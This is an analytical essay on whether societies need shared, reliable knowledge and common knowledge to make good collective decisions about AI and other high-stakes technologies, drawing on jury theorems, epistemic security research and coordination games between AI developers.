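# Shared knowledge and collective decisions about AI and other high-stakes technologies

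## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Parliaments pass laws about powerful technologies, governments sign treaties, companies agree on standards, and voters replace the people in charge. Each of these is a collective decision, meaning a choice that binds or commits a group, whether by vote, law, negotiation or coordinated action. High-stakes technologies, such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and artificial intelligence (AI), are those whose use or misuse could bring a society very large or irreversible gains or harms. An old worry is that such decisions go badly when people lack shared knowledge, meaning reliable information that most of the people concerned can get, understand and check.

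In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, Ben Goldhaber and Oliver Sourbut write that societies work out what to do through public discussion, which depends on "reliable, broadly shared access" to knowledge and on "situational awareness". Both should cover the stakes that matter most, the differing interests that people have in the outcome, and their common prospects. Goldhaber and Sourbut work at the Future of Life Foundation but wrote in a personal capacity. Most of their essay proposes a "full epistemic stack", software for gathering information, structuring it into claims and evidence, and assessing it. The claim about societies is a starting point for that proposal. They don't argue for it, so the case for it has to come from elsewhere.

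Suppose a country must decide whether to slow AI development, for instance by limiting the computing power a company may use to train a new model. The stakes are what the country could gain or lose either way, such as delayed medicines or prevented accidents. Interests are what different people want from the outcome, which will differ between a patient waiting for a drug, an illustrator losing commissions and a general watching a rival army. Prospects are the futures open to all of them together, which depend partly on whether other countries would also slow down if asked.

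A society can meet one part of this demand and fail another. A company's private safety tests may be accurate but useless to a parliament that cannot see them. A false rumour about a secret military programme may reach everybody. Voters may have good public figures on what AI systems can do without knowing what agreement a neighbouring country would sign.

The demand for access is modest. Goldhaber and Sourbut expect that most people usually won't trace a claim to its origins, but they want tracing to be easy, and they want this to be common knowledge, so that everyone knows that everyone knows it is easy. They think it would be enough for people to agree on what the positions are, what the best case for each is, and where the gaps are, even if they disagree on conclusions.

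### From the cockpit to the country

"Situational awareness" is a term from aviation and the military. The most widely used model of it, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels, which are perception (taking in the relevant facts), comprehension (working out what they mean together) and projection (anticipating what comes next). For example, a pilot sees the altimeter reading fall, understands that the aircraft is now lower than the ridge ahead, and anticipates hitting the ridge in about a minute unless the aircraft climbs. In their review of the concept, *Let's put a person back into Cyber-Physical-Social research*, Teichmann, Kaugerand and colleagues (2025) explain that knowledge counts as situational awareness only if it bears on the present situation and on the person's goals.

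For the country weighing a slowdown, perception would mean knowing which AI systems exist and what they can do. Comprehension would mean knowing what those abilities imply for, say, employment or how easily a small group could build a weapon. Projection would mean having a fair idea of where things will stand in three years with and without the slowdown. A citizen who reads every product announcement may know plenty about what current systems can do but have almost no idea where either choice would lead.

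Public-health researchers have already extended the three levels of situational awareness from pilots to emergency teams. *Conceptual Framework for Understanding Incident Management Systems During Public Health Emergencies* treats situational awareness as critical to an emergency response because responders have to match their countermeasures to the actual threat. But an emergency team has someone in command and a common aim. A society has many aims, and this changes the concept more than the larger number of people does. A pilot's goal comes with the job, so we can decide which dials matter without asking what the pilot wants. Citizens who want different things from AI need different facts, and each also needs to know what the others want. This is a good reason to list interests as a separate subject of knowledge.

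It is also unclear who would hold a society's awareness. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, locate awareness in a whole system of people and devices. In their example of a fire, a gas analyser registers toxic fumes, the firefighter carrying it reads the meter and pauses in a doorway, and the incident commander, who sees only the pause, orders the crew back to the vehicles. The crew gets out even though no one has the full picture. Stanton and colleagues, who also observed officers in a simulated frigate control room, conclude that shared awareness is not always desirable, because people with different jobs need different but compatible pictures of the situation.

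Endsley answered this school and other critics in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), where she attributed their objections to misreadings of her model. Teichmann and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether awareness belongs to individuals or to systems.

If Stanton and colleagues are right, a country could make sensible decisions about AI even if most voters knew little about it, as long as the knowledge held by engineers, ministers and trade unions fitted together and each group knew whom to ask. But training, rank and a common enemy help a frigate's officers keep a compatible understanding of their situation, and a country has nothing comparable to keep an AI company's understanding of its own systems compatible with the legislature's.

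Deception is a further problem for the public. Cockpit instruments can fail, but normally nobody has a motive to falsify their readings. *Combating Information Attacks in the Age of the Internet* (Endsley, 2018) argues that misinformation on websites and social media has divided the general public on basic facts about the economy, climate change and vaccination. It attributes the split to deliberate attacks, the way social networks spread material, poor presentation, poor judgement of sources, and people's habit of rejecting what conflicts with their beliefs. Teichmann and colleagues add that several "public mental models" can coexist in one society, and that these networks of belief and attitude are not necessarily true. A whole population can therefore share a mistaken picture of AI.

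### Epistemic security

If people can corrupt a society's information, deliberately or through carelessness, the society needs to protect it. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines epistemic security as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes through which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. GFMD's *Epistemic security* uses this focus on processes to distinguish the idea from information integrity, which concerns the quality of content. A newspaper in an epistemically secure country may still print a false story about AI, but rivals and readers should catch it.

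The 2020 work grew out of workshops that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) held with British defence scientists. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* describes the method. Participants developed six scenarios:

- a global health crisis
- a character assassination
- a state fake-news campaign
- an economic collapse
- a xenophobic ethnic cleansing
- "epistemic babble", in which the general population can no longer tell truth from fiction

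For each one, they identified the actors and looked for weak points. The map of the health crisis shows adversaries in red, the groups fighting the crisis in blue, the affected public in green, and the places where somebody could intervene in yellow.

Four trends came up repeatedly. First, modern technology makes it easier for people to interfere with decisions, whether maliciously or by mistake. Second, information is so abundant that attention is scarce, which means essential facts miss the people who need them and publishers sacrifice accuracy to get noticed. Third, insular communities form quickly and reject whatever challenges them. Fourth, the technologies that produce and relay information make it harder to judge how far to trust a given source. Scarce attention can cause harm even when nobody lies. In the country debating a slowdown, for example, an accurate official assessment of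 AI risk could go unread.

*Tackling threats to informed decision making in democratic societies* makes seven recommendations, including creating stronger deterrents to spreading falsehoods and promoting reliable, decision-relevant information. It also warns that a list of narrow fixes may do more harm than good, because a remedy for one weakness can worsen another.

Workshops of this kind can show how a crisis might unfold, but not how often crises happen or how much of the damage comes from bad information. The best evidence for their value is the pandemic scenario, which according to distillations/constellations' *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026) dates from 2018 and already included disinformation and speculation about the disease's origin. The scenario did anticipate real events, though this is not very surprising because planners had feared a pandemic for decades.

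In January 2026 the British think tank Demos published a successor, Seger's *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026). In *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, Seger (2026) reports that 30 experts from industry, academia and government met in September 2025 and worked through four new scenarios. In one, deepfakes blame a minority for a far-right chemical attack. In another, corrupted digital records undermine the courts. In a third, a foreign power uses its control of digital infrastructure as leverage. The fourth is a financial crash.

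The Demos work adds a detailed account of how bad information can start a crisis as well as slow the response to one, and the crash scenario shows this best. Hostile states first weaken confidence in British banks with exaggerated but plausible stories. Small, real thefts from accounts then come to light, and people take them as proof of a cover-up. Panic spreads through messaging apps and faked videos of trusted financial figures, the banks' systems can't cope with the withdrawals, and one bank's request for Treasury help seems to confirm that everything is collapsing.

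Part of this happened in 2019, when false rumours on WhatsApp led customers of Metro Bank to withdraw money, although the bank was solvent. The bank's share price really was falling, which made the rumours more credible.

A bank run is a special case, though, because depositors act separately and within hours, and their fear of a collapse helps cause it. A parliament debating an AI slowdown has months, committees and expert witnesses, so people can stop believing a rumour long before the vote. Seger's other British case is a closer comparison. After an attack in Southport in 2024, official information came late, and invented stories about the perpetrator's identity spread before the riots that followed. A government or company that publishes little about its strongest AI systems leaves the public without official information for even longer, which gives invented stories a similar opening.

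### Values and power

Many bad or stalled decisions have nothing to do with missing knowledge. Two citizens may accept the same estimate, that a five-year slowdown would delay a cancer treatment and lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and still vote on opposite sides because they weigh today's patients and future people differently. More facts will not settle their disagreement. A whole country may also know the facts and want the slowdown, but lack the power to achieve it because its companies can move abroad or a rival refuses to join. Goldhaber and Sourbut concede that making sense of the world isn't sufficient without will, creativity and the means to coordinate.

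A rough way to tell these cases apart is to imagine that everyone concerned had the same reliable information. If the decision would change, knowledge was missing. If people would still disagree, the dispute was about values. If they would agree and still nothing would happen, the obstacle was power. Real cases are messier because these causes overlap. People who dislike a policy on principle tend to dispute the facts behind it too, and a government may feel powerless to slow down alone only because it doesn't know that its rival would be willing to do the same.

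### The argument in four premises

The worry about shared knowledge can now take the form of an argument.

1. Good collective decisions about high-stakes technologies need reliable, broadly accessible knowledge of stakes, interests and prospects.
2. Access to this knowledge is eroding, or is falling behind what the decisions require.
3. The shortfall is large enough to change what societies decide.
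4. The shortfall also weakens a society's ability to repair it.

The first three premises together imply that societies are making worse decisions than they otherwise would. The fourth makes the problem urgent. Without it, the problem may be just as serious, but a society could delay fixing it and lose only time.

The word "need" in the first premise covers two mechanisms, one that depends on knowledge being shared and one that depends on it being reliable. CSER's researchers argue that collective action is less likely when people have no shared belief about the nature of a crisis or about whether a proposed response would work. This is plausible, but it applies to false beliefs as well as true ones. Citizens who all wrongly believed AI was harmless could easily agree on a policy. Reliability helps in a different way, by making the policy they agree on more likely to be a good one. The premise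 is also too strong if it means that no society ever decides well without shared, reliable knowledge, since some are lucky and some delegate to competent experts. It is defensible if it means that societies with this knowledge decide better on average.

The second premise joins two claims with an "or", and the evidence for them differs. The claim of outright erosion is contestable. Seger herself grants, in International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security*, that good information has never been easier to make accessible and that in this respect the world is "more epistemically secure than ever before". She adds that people must also be sensitive to the information they receive. Goldhaber and Sourbut leave open whether the fragility they describe is new or perennial. But Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, find emerging evidence for each of three ways AI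 could degrade a society's reasoning: by persuading and manipulating people, by tempting them to hand over their thinking, and through feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas in circulation.

The claim that knowledge is falling behind need is better supported, at least for AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is now robust evidence on some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but the evidence on risks from future capabilities still comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Policymakers therefore face an "evidence dilemma", because they must rely on limited evidence if they act early and may be too late if they wait. The country considering a slowdown faces this dilemma, and would face it even if its newspapers and social networks were working as well as they ever have.

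There is far less evidence on the third premise, which is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Scenarios can't settle it. In the Metro Bank case, false information changed what thousands of individuals did within days, but the case doesn't show a legislature passing a different law. Even a large shortfall can make no difference if the few people who decide are well informed, or if the same option would win under any plausible reading of the facts. To establish the premise for the AI slowdown, someone would have to name the missing fact and give reasons to think that knowing it would have changed the vote.

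The reasoning behind the fourth premise is that repairs are collective decisions too. The Demos experts' seven areas for action include reviving local news, managing AI risks and writing crisis rules for online platforms, and a government can do none of these well if its citizens cannot agree on whether anything is wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that it may be critical to act before the capacity to handle risks erodes. They are right to say "may", because the spiral can also reverse. A visible failure such as a bank run or a riot can alarm people into fixing what they had neglected, and Yang and colleagues think AI could be an unprecedented lever for improving how societies reason, though not by default.

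## How much a society needs to know to decide well

The first premise, that good collective decisions need reliable, broadly accessible knowledge, doesn't specify how much knowledge they need or how many people must have it. *Why We Need Epistemic Rights*, a chapter on democracy and the media, gives about the most demanding answer possible, that people can take part in decisions as equals only if they share the same information and knowledge and understand its significance. In the country weighing an AI slowdown, every voter would then need to know roughly what the best-informed voter knows. No country meets this standard, and the chapter concedes that people have to trust specialists on subjects like climate change and security, usually without judging whether the specialists are right. Its argument is also mainly about equality, and a society that shares its knowledge equally could still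 decide badly if it knows too little.

### Many people who each know a little

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet put forward a theorem that seems to show that a society needs to know very little to decide well. Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct. Suppose also that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the votes are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right does not change the chance that another is. Then a larger group is more likely to choose correctly than a smaller one (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

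If each voter is right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, a majority of three is right roughly 57% of the time. This happens when all three are right (0.55³, or about 17%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 41%). With 101 voters the figure is about 84%, and with 1,001 it is over 99%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where the bias shows more reliably as the number of tosses grows.

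If each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority vote among 101 people is right about 16% of the time, and one among 1,001 people is right less than 1% of the time. A large electorate magnifies its members' slight tendency to be right or wrong, so a slightly misled public can do far worse than one of its members picked at random.

The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. That includes whether a slowdown would lower the chance of a catastrophe, but perhaps not whether the lower chance is worth a delayed cancer drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less demanding variant in which each voter judges only which option serves their own interests. Under similar conditions, the majority tends to find the option that is better for most voters. An illustrator would need to know about illustration, but not about AI in general. However, this variant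 ignores how much each person gains or loses, so a tiny gain for 51% of people outweighs ruin for the other 49%. And when a catastrophe would hit everyone, working out your own interest is as hard as working out the country's.

### Mistakes that people share

Independence is the condition that most obviously fails. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other in the polling booth, but by then they have read the same newspapers and learned the same ways of thinking. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading, and so more likely that others are wrong too.

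Correlation between votes can greatly reduce the benefit of adding voters. Each vote counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If votes are independent, the share of right votes in a group of n has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is each voter's chance of being right. If every pair of votes has a correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The share then varies as much as it would in a group of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters, a number statisticians call the effective size. With r = 0.1, a fairly weak correlation, a thousand voters provide about as much information as ten independent ones. A million voters hardly do better, because the effective size can never exceed 1/r. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of ten or so independent voters is right only a little over 60% of the time.

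The result can be even worse, depending on where the correlation comes from. In one model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. If a thousand voters each have a one-in-three chance of copying the leader and otherwise judge for themselves, the correlation between any two of them is about 0.1. But the copiers all vote the same way and nearly always decide the outcome. The majority is then right when the leader is right, which is 55% of the time if the leader is no wiser than anyone else, so the vote is no more accurate than one person's judgment.

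Theorists have tried to repair Condorcet's result by requiring only that votes be independent given the shared evidence. This is much more plausible, but voters must then do better than chance whatever the evidence, even when a witness is lying convincingly. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's version drops this demand and assumes, roughly, that evidence helps people more often than it misleads them. Larger groups still do better, but only up to a ceiling, which is the probability that the evidence points the right way plus half the probability that it points neither way. Suppose the published tests of AI systems give a true picture in eight cases out of ten and a false one in two. However many voters rely on those tests, the majority will be right no more than about 80% of the time.

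This complicates the first premise, which requires knowledge to be both reliable and shared. People who all learn from one source, whether it is a government report, a television channel or a popular AI model, also pick up its mistakes. I think people should still share what they know. Discussion makes votes less independent, but it also gives each person more information, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it usually improves judgement, although it occasionally leads to a cascade of bad opinion. But relying on a single authoritative source to inform a country is risky. Several independent sources that anyone can compare would do more good, even if none of them were better on its own.

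### Knowledge that nobody can collect

So far the relevant evidence has been something everyone could in principle look at, but Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that much useful knowledge exists only in scattered pieces, among people who know about an idle machine, a half-empty ship or a colleague whose skills are underused. A central planner can't ask for it all, because it would have to arrive as statistics, which lump together things whose differences may be what matters. Either the person on the spot must make the decision, or some system must pass on what the decider needs to know.

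People learn about AI's effects through their work. A translator knows which kinds of jobs no longer come in, and a nurse may know that staff on the ward have stopped reading a program's warnings. A ministry that surveys them will get averages, and it may never think to ask about the warnings.

But Hayek's argument also counts against the first premise. In his best-known example, tin becomes scarce, the price rises, and thousands of firms sensibly use less of it, though almost none of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. If all collective problems were like this, a society could manage with very little shared knowledge.

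Many decisions about AI can't be left to markets or individuals. The price of tin carries information because people buy and sell tin. There is no comparable market in the risk that an AI model helps somebody make a weapon, since most of the people who would suffer are not party to any sale. A limit on computing power is also a single rule for a whole country, so individuals can't each decide it for themselves. Societies have to gather the information they need through hearings, complaints, strikes and elections, which are slower and cruder than prices.

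Hayek conceded that, for scientific knowledge, a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to know what there is to know. He added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts.

### The case for leaving it to a few

If experts can know the science, perhaps it doesn't matter much what everyone else knows. The American journalist Walter Lippmann came close to this view in *The phantom public* (1925), which attacked the ideal of the "omnicompetent citizen", who has a worthwhile opinion on every public question. He admitted that he couldn't live up to it himself, although following public affairs was his job. A civics textbook he had been reading listed twelve problems for cities alone, but didn't explain how somebody with work and children could keep up with them. He didn't think better schools would help, because the problems change faster than teachers can teach them.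 Many people also don't want the task. In the Chicago mayoral election of 1923, about 723,000 of 1.4 million eligible people voted, and around a quarter of the non-voters whom researchers interviewed said they weren't interested. Lippmann thought the public should occasionally support workable rules and leave the governing to others.

The economist Anthony Downs gave a reason to expect this in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose the right AI policy is worth £1,000 to you, and your vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether it is adopted. Then voting correctly is worth a tenth of a penny to you, which is less than the value of a minute spent reading about the policy. Downs called the result rational ignorance. People who enjoy politics or feel a duty to follow it will still learn something, but the theory predicts that most people will know much more about a car they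 plan to buy than about a law they will vote on.

Ignorance alone needn't do much damage. If 200 of 10,000 voters know the right answer and the rest toss coins, the coin tosses mostly cancel out, the informed 200 usually decide the result, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. In this example, a well-informed 2% is enough, and no one needs to lose the vote.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that the mistakes do not cancel. He compared the answers of American economists and the general public to the same questions, and found that the public's answers leaned consistently one way, for instance by underrating the benefits of foreign trade. Critics can reply that this comparison assumes the economists are right. But whoever is right about trade, a small shared bias can outweigh the informed voters. If the 9,800 uninformed voters are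 right 48% of the time instead of 50%, the majority is right less than 3% of the time.

Jason Brennan went further in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argued that people have a right to competent government and that societies should be willing to try epistocracy, a system that gives more power to those who know more, for example by requiring voters to pass a test.

### What everyone else contributes

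The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* describes as a defence of participatory democracy. Dewey accepted that citizens can't carry out expert investigations, but he thought they needed only to be able to judge how the experts' findings bear on their common concerns. He also thought experts needed citizens, just as a shoemaker, who knows best how to mend a shoe, needs the wearer to say where it pinches. He believed that a class of experts cut off from the public would end up serving its own interests.

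Elizabeth Anderson, who builds on Dewey, rejects Condorcet's assumptions as implausible. She treats policies as experiments and values democracy because people can learn from elections, protests and a free press how well they worked. In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) she cites village groups in South Asia that managed forests badly because they left out women, who gathered much of the firewood and knew things about the forest that the men didn't. The men on the committees may well have been the better-educated villagers, so a test of general knowledge would not have fixed the problem.

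Hélène Landemore, in *Democratic Reason* (2013), and Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), are more sympathetic to the mathematics. Landemore stresses that people who think differently catch each other's mistakes, and that the simplest way to bring different ways of thinking into a decision is to include many people. Goodin and Spiekermann stress the number of voters. Five independent experts who are each right 80% of the time produce a right majority about 94% of the time, while 1,001 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time do so 99.9% of the time. Even a planner who knew exactly how competent everyone was would still count the ordinary voters. The best rule would weight each vote by competence. With these figures, an expert's vote should count about seven times as much as an ordinary one, and seven ordinary voters who independently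 reached the same view would just outweigh the expert.

All of this assumes that the voters are independent. With a correlation of 0.1, the public's figure falls to about 60%, and the five experts easily do better. But experts share mistakes too, because they go to the same universities, read the same journals and, in the case of AI, often work for the same few companies. If the correlation among the five is 0.5, they are worth fewer than two independent experts. So the argument between the two camps is less about how ignorant the public is than about whose errors are more alike, and the answer may well differ for vaccines, tariffs and AI.

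Epistocracy also faces Hayek's problem that somebody has to decide who is competent. The philosopher David Estlund grants that some people are probably better judges than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could fairly object to being ruled by them. This is an argument about legitimacy, and an epistocrat might accept some unfairness in return for better decisions. But there is also a practical problem, because whoever writes the test of competence will be tempted to write one that their own supporters pass.

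### Policies, experts and failures

How much a public needs to know depends on what it has to do. Choosing a policy directly requires the most knowledge. In a referendum on limiting computing power, a voter would want to know what larger AI models could do, whether the limit was enforceable and how rival countries would react. Lippmann was surely right that most people won't find the time to learn this, but most countries decide such things through legislatures and agencies rather than by referendum.

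People need less knowledge to choose whom to trust than to judge the evidence themselves. Someone who can't follow a safety test can still ask who paid for it, whether the testers' earlier predictions came true, and whether experts with nothing to gain agree with them. But these facts have to be public, and people need some skill at telling a real expert from someone who only sounds confident. Low trust can also be healthy when it is deserved. Seger reports that only 43% of Britons believe their government is trustworthy, which is a problem only if the government deserves more trust.

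People can notice some failures with hardly any knowledge, as with Dewey's shoe. They don't need a report to know they have lost their savings or their jobs, and a government that fears the next election has a reason to fix what hurts them. This is probably why democracies get by with voters who know so little. But relying on voters to notice failure works only when harm is visible, arrives fairly soon and leaves time for correction. It works badly for radiation, whose health effects can take years to appear, and it wouldn't work at all for an engineered pandemic, because by the time people felt the failure it would be too late to choose a different policy.

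With the most dangerous technologies, the public has to notice warnings, such as a near miss or a failed safety test. People don't learn about these from daily life, so someone has to record them, publish them and explain what they mean. I think the first premise is strongest here. A country can do well with voters who couldn't design an AI policy, as long as they can tell which experts to believe and can find out about near misses before a disaster.

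### A requirement that rises

If a society needs to know more to handle dangerous technologies than to handle ordinary politics, that need should grow as such technologies multiply. Seger (2023) argues this in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). She defines a "threshold level of epistemic security" as the level a society needs to prepare for and respond to the risks it faces, and she argues that this threshold is rising. Her argument doesn't depend on epistemic security being especially poor today, or on the threats to it getting much worse. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk* lists the three features she means by epistemic security: how accessible information is, how safe the information environment is, and how well people respond to the quality of the information they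 receive. A society could improve on all three and still fall further behind the rising threshold.

A society can become better informed and still be in more danger if it has to make more high-stakes decisions. Suppose it faces ten decisions in which a mistake would be irreversible, and has a 99% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all ten right is about 90%. Now suppose it becomes better informed and halves its error rate, so that it gets each decision right 99.5% of the time, but new technologies lead to a hundred such decisions. Its chance of getting them all right falls to about 61%.

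The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the number of irreversible decisions growing faster than the error rate falls. Several writers believe something like this is happening. *A Full Epistemic Stack*, another posting of Goldhaber and Sourbut's essay, attributes the urgency of their project partly to rising stakes. The Consilience Project argues that information is becoming more complex much faster than people can learn. One of its examples is the sea. A fisherman could once judge it well enough by looking at it, but judging it now also involves acidity, microplastics and stored carbon, which only networks of sensors can detect. The example shows that there is more to know, but not that fishermen, or the governments that regulate them, are less able to cope than they were two generations ago, when fishermen had no warning about acidity.

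In her 2026 report for Demos, Seger adds that epistemic security is becoming harder to defend, but her 2023 argument does not depend on this claim.

There is a risk that no evidence could count against this argument. If we infer the threshold from how a crisis turns out, any outcome will fit, because we will conclude that a society knew enough whenever it handled the crisis well and too little whenever it didn't. To test the argument, researchers would have to estimate beforehand how much people need to know to meet a given threat, and then compare societies that differ in what their people know but are similar in wealth and in the competence of their governments. If the less informed societies did just as well against the same disease or financial panic, that would be evidence that public knowledge matters less than Seger thinks. So would a record of small expert bodies handling ever greater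 dangers well while the public knew nothing about them.

The argument would also fail if technology lowered the threshold as often as it raised it. People who live near a boiler need to know less about it if it has a safety valve. A vaccine that gives lifelong protection after one injection requires less public understanding than months of distancing and mask-wearing. If AI developers found an inexpensive way to make their models reliably refuse dangerous requests, the public would need to know less about those models, although someone would still have to check that the method worked.

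There is also a political objection. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) criticise scholars of existential risk for wanting to secure humanity against an ever longer list of dangers, and cite Seger's work on the spread of knowledge as an example. They fear that this thinking leads towards surveillance and policing on a planetary scale. A threshold that keeps rising could give governments a permanent excuse to control what people read. That is a reason to be careful about remedies, but the threshold may still be rising. A government that responded by censoring its critics would silence some of the people most likely to notice its mistakes.

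## Common knowledge: knowing what others know

The country weighing an AI slowdown could have informed citizens, honest experts and prompt warnings, and still do nothing. Suppose the members of its parliament know enough about AI and most privately favour a slowdown, but each wrongly thinks the others would vote it down. Nobody proposes one, because each member expects to lose the vote and anger some powerful companies.

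Telling each member the truth in private might not help. If a pollster shows each of them separately that most colleagues support the slowdown, they will all know it has a majority, but each may assume that the others haven't heard and will stay cautious. The majority is then mutual knowledge, because everyone knows about it. It is common knowledge only if everyone also knows that everyone knows, knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end. A show of hands in the chamber would achieve this at once, because the members would see the hands and see each other looking.

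### Where common knowledge comes from

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis set out to explain how people keep to customs such as driving on the left without ever having agreed on them. A driver keeps left because she expects others to, and they expect the same of her. People can't think through infinitely many layers of knowing, but Lewis saw that they don't have to if some state of affairs meets three conditions: everyone has reason to believe it holds, it indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this, and it indicates the fact in question to everyone. The show of hands meets all three, and anyone who trusts the others to reason normally can work out as many layers as they like.

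Robert Aumann put the idea into mathematical form in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He described a person's knowledge by sorting all possible situations into groups, putting two situations in the same group if the person can't tell them apart. You know something if it is true in every situation in the group that contains the actual one. It is common knowledge between us if it is true in every situation we can reach from the actual one by a chain of steps, each between two situations that at least one of us can't tell apart.

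Aumann then proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, because each person would treat the other's number as evidence and adjust. So if one AI researcher openly puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another openly puts it at 20%, and neither changes their estimate, they must have started from different assumptions, or at least one of them isn't reasoning as the theorem requires. Disagreements like this are common, which suggests that making everyone's position public will not by itself produce agreement. But people can still learn where others stand, which may be enough for them to act together.

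Societies have long had ways of producing common knowledge. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe explained public ceremonies, and meeting places where people sit facing each other, as two of them. He also found that companies selling products people want more when others have them too, such as a new kind of computer, paid more per viewer to advertise on the most popular television programmes. A leaflet delivered to every home could give the same people the same message, but they wouldn't know who else had read it.

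### Two developers

Turning private knowledge into common knowledge matters most when the right choice depends on what someone else will do. For example, two AI developers might each be deciding whether to slow down. The table shows what one of them gains or loses.

| | The other slows down | The other carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 2 | −3 |
| Carry on | 0 | 0 |

If a developer thinks the other developer will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average, which is above zero only if p is above 60%.

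Now suppose both developers would like a joint slowdown, and each is 90% sure that the other would too. A willing developer will slow down only if it is confident that the other is also willing, and each thinks there is just a 50% chance that the other has this confidence. Each therefore puts the chance of the other slowing down at 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, and both carry on.

The two chief executives then appear on the same stage, and each says that their company would take part in a joint slowdown. Each has now seen the other hear them say so. They learn nothing about AI and little about each other's wishes, which they had mostly guessed. But if being seen to hear each other raises the second probability from 50% to 90%, the chance that the other slows down becomes 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and both slow down.

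The example is optimistic in assuming that a developer gains nothing by carrying on while the other slows down, when it might win the other's customers. If that gain is worth 1, each developer needs to be 75% sure that the other will slow down, instead of 60%. If it is worth more than 2, carrying on is better whatever the other does. This last case is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the actual race between AI companies as one. If that is right, speeches on a stage achieve little, because a developer that plans to race ahead also has reason to promise a slowdown. The companies would need inspections or penalties that change the numbers in the table.

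The game a company is playing depends on what it thinks is at stake. A developer that thinks an uncontrolled race could end in disaster for everyone, including itself, has little to gain from winning and resembles the developers in the table. A developer that sees only market share at stake is in a prisoner's dilemma. A company may move from one game to the other as its view of the danger changes.

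### How much certainty is enough

People who can only send each other messages cannot reach common knowledge in the strict sense. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with his "electronic mail game". In a version with the two developers, slowing down is worthwhile only if a danger is real, and only developer A can see whether it is. If the danger is real, A's computer automatically emails B, B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. One message in a hundred is lost this way.

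If B hears nothing, B assumes that there is probably no danger and carries on. Now suppose A has sent the first email and received no reply. Either the email never arrived or B's reply didn't. The first is slightly more likely, because B could only have replied if the email had arrived. So A sees less than a 50% chance that B knows about the danger, which is below the 60% that A needs, and A carries on. B, having received one email but no confirmation of the reply, can work out what A would do without the reply, and faces the same odds about whether it arrived. So B carries on too. The argument repeats at every step, and the developers never slow down together, even if a hundred emails get through. (It works whenever slowing down alone costs more than slowing down together gains, as here.)

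Rubinstein himself found it hard to imagine that a real person who saw 17 messages on the screen would still hold back. In the same year, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet relaxed the definition of common knowledge to "common p-belief", where everyone thinks a fact has a probability of at least p, everyone thinks there is a probability of at least p that everyone thinks this, and so on. When p is close to 1, people can behave almost as they would with common knowledge.

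Suppose a regulator announces the danger in a broadcast, and each developer has a 1% chance of missing it. A developer who sees the broadcast can be 99% sure that the other saw it too, far above the 60% required. Both can safely follow the rule "slow down if you see it", and only about 2% of the time will just one of them slow down. One broadcast works better than a hundred emails because neither developer has to wonder whether the last message arrived.

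So the objection that common knowledge is unattainable is correct but matters little. A public event can work if most people see it, expect most others to have seen it, and can easily check that it is genuine. It doesn't guarantee success, because both developers carrying on is also a stable outcome: each does best by carrying on if it expects the other to. Each developer therefore needs to be confident about what the other will do, as well as what it knows.

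### Settling on the wrong thing

A false belief coordinates people as well as common knowledge does if everyone holds it and expects everyone else to hold it, as in a bank run. If AI developers all assume that nobody will ever slow down, each has good reason to race, and their racing confirms the assumption.

Harmful customs can last for centuries in this way. Chinese families used to bind their daughters' feet, and the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that the custom persisted because a daughter with natural feet could not find a husband, so no family could stop alone. It collapsed within about a generation after groups of parents publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledges gave each family a reason to expect that others would stop too.

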